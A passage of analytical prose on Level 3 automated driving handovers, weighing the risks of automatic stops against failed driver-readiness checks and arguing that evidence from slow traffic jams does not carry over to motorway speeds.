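That seems the sounder rule, because it makes the machine check every condition the handover depends on. It also narrows the dispute to what happens when a handover goes wrong, and the two kinds of failure need separate answers. If nobody responds, safety depends on the automatic stop. If a million cars each issued one request a day and 99% of drivers responded in time, the other 1% would produce 10,000 automatic stops every day, some in the fast lane of a clear motorway at night.

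If the driver responds but has not understood the situation, the car never makes its stop, so better places to stop would not help. Safety then depends on the readiness check, which is the part of the protocol that sensors do worst. Both failures are less severe in slow traffic, because the car can stop within a few dozen metres and the surrounding vehicles are also slow. The case for Level 3 is therefore much stronger at 60 km/h in a jam than at 130 km/h, and evidence from traffic jams should not count as proof for the higher speed.
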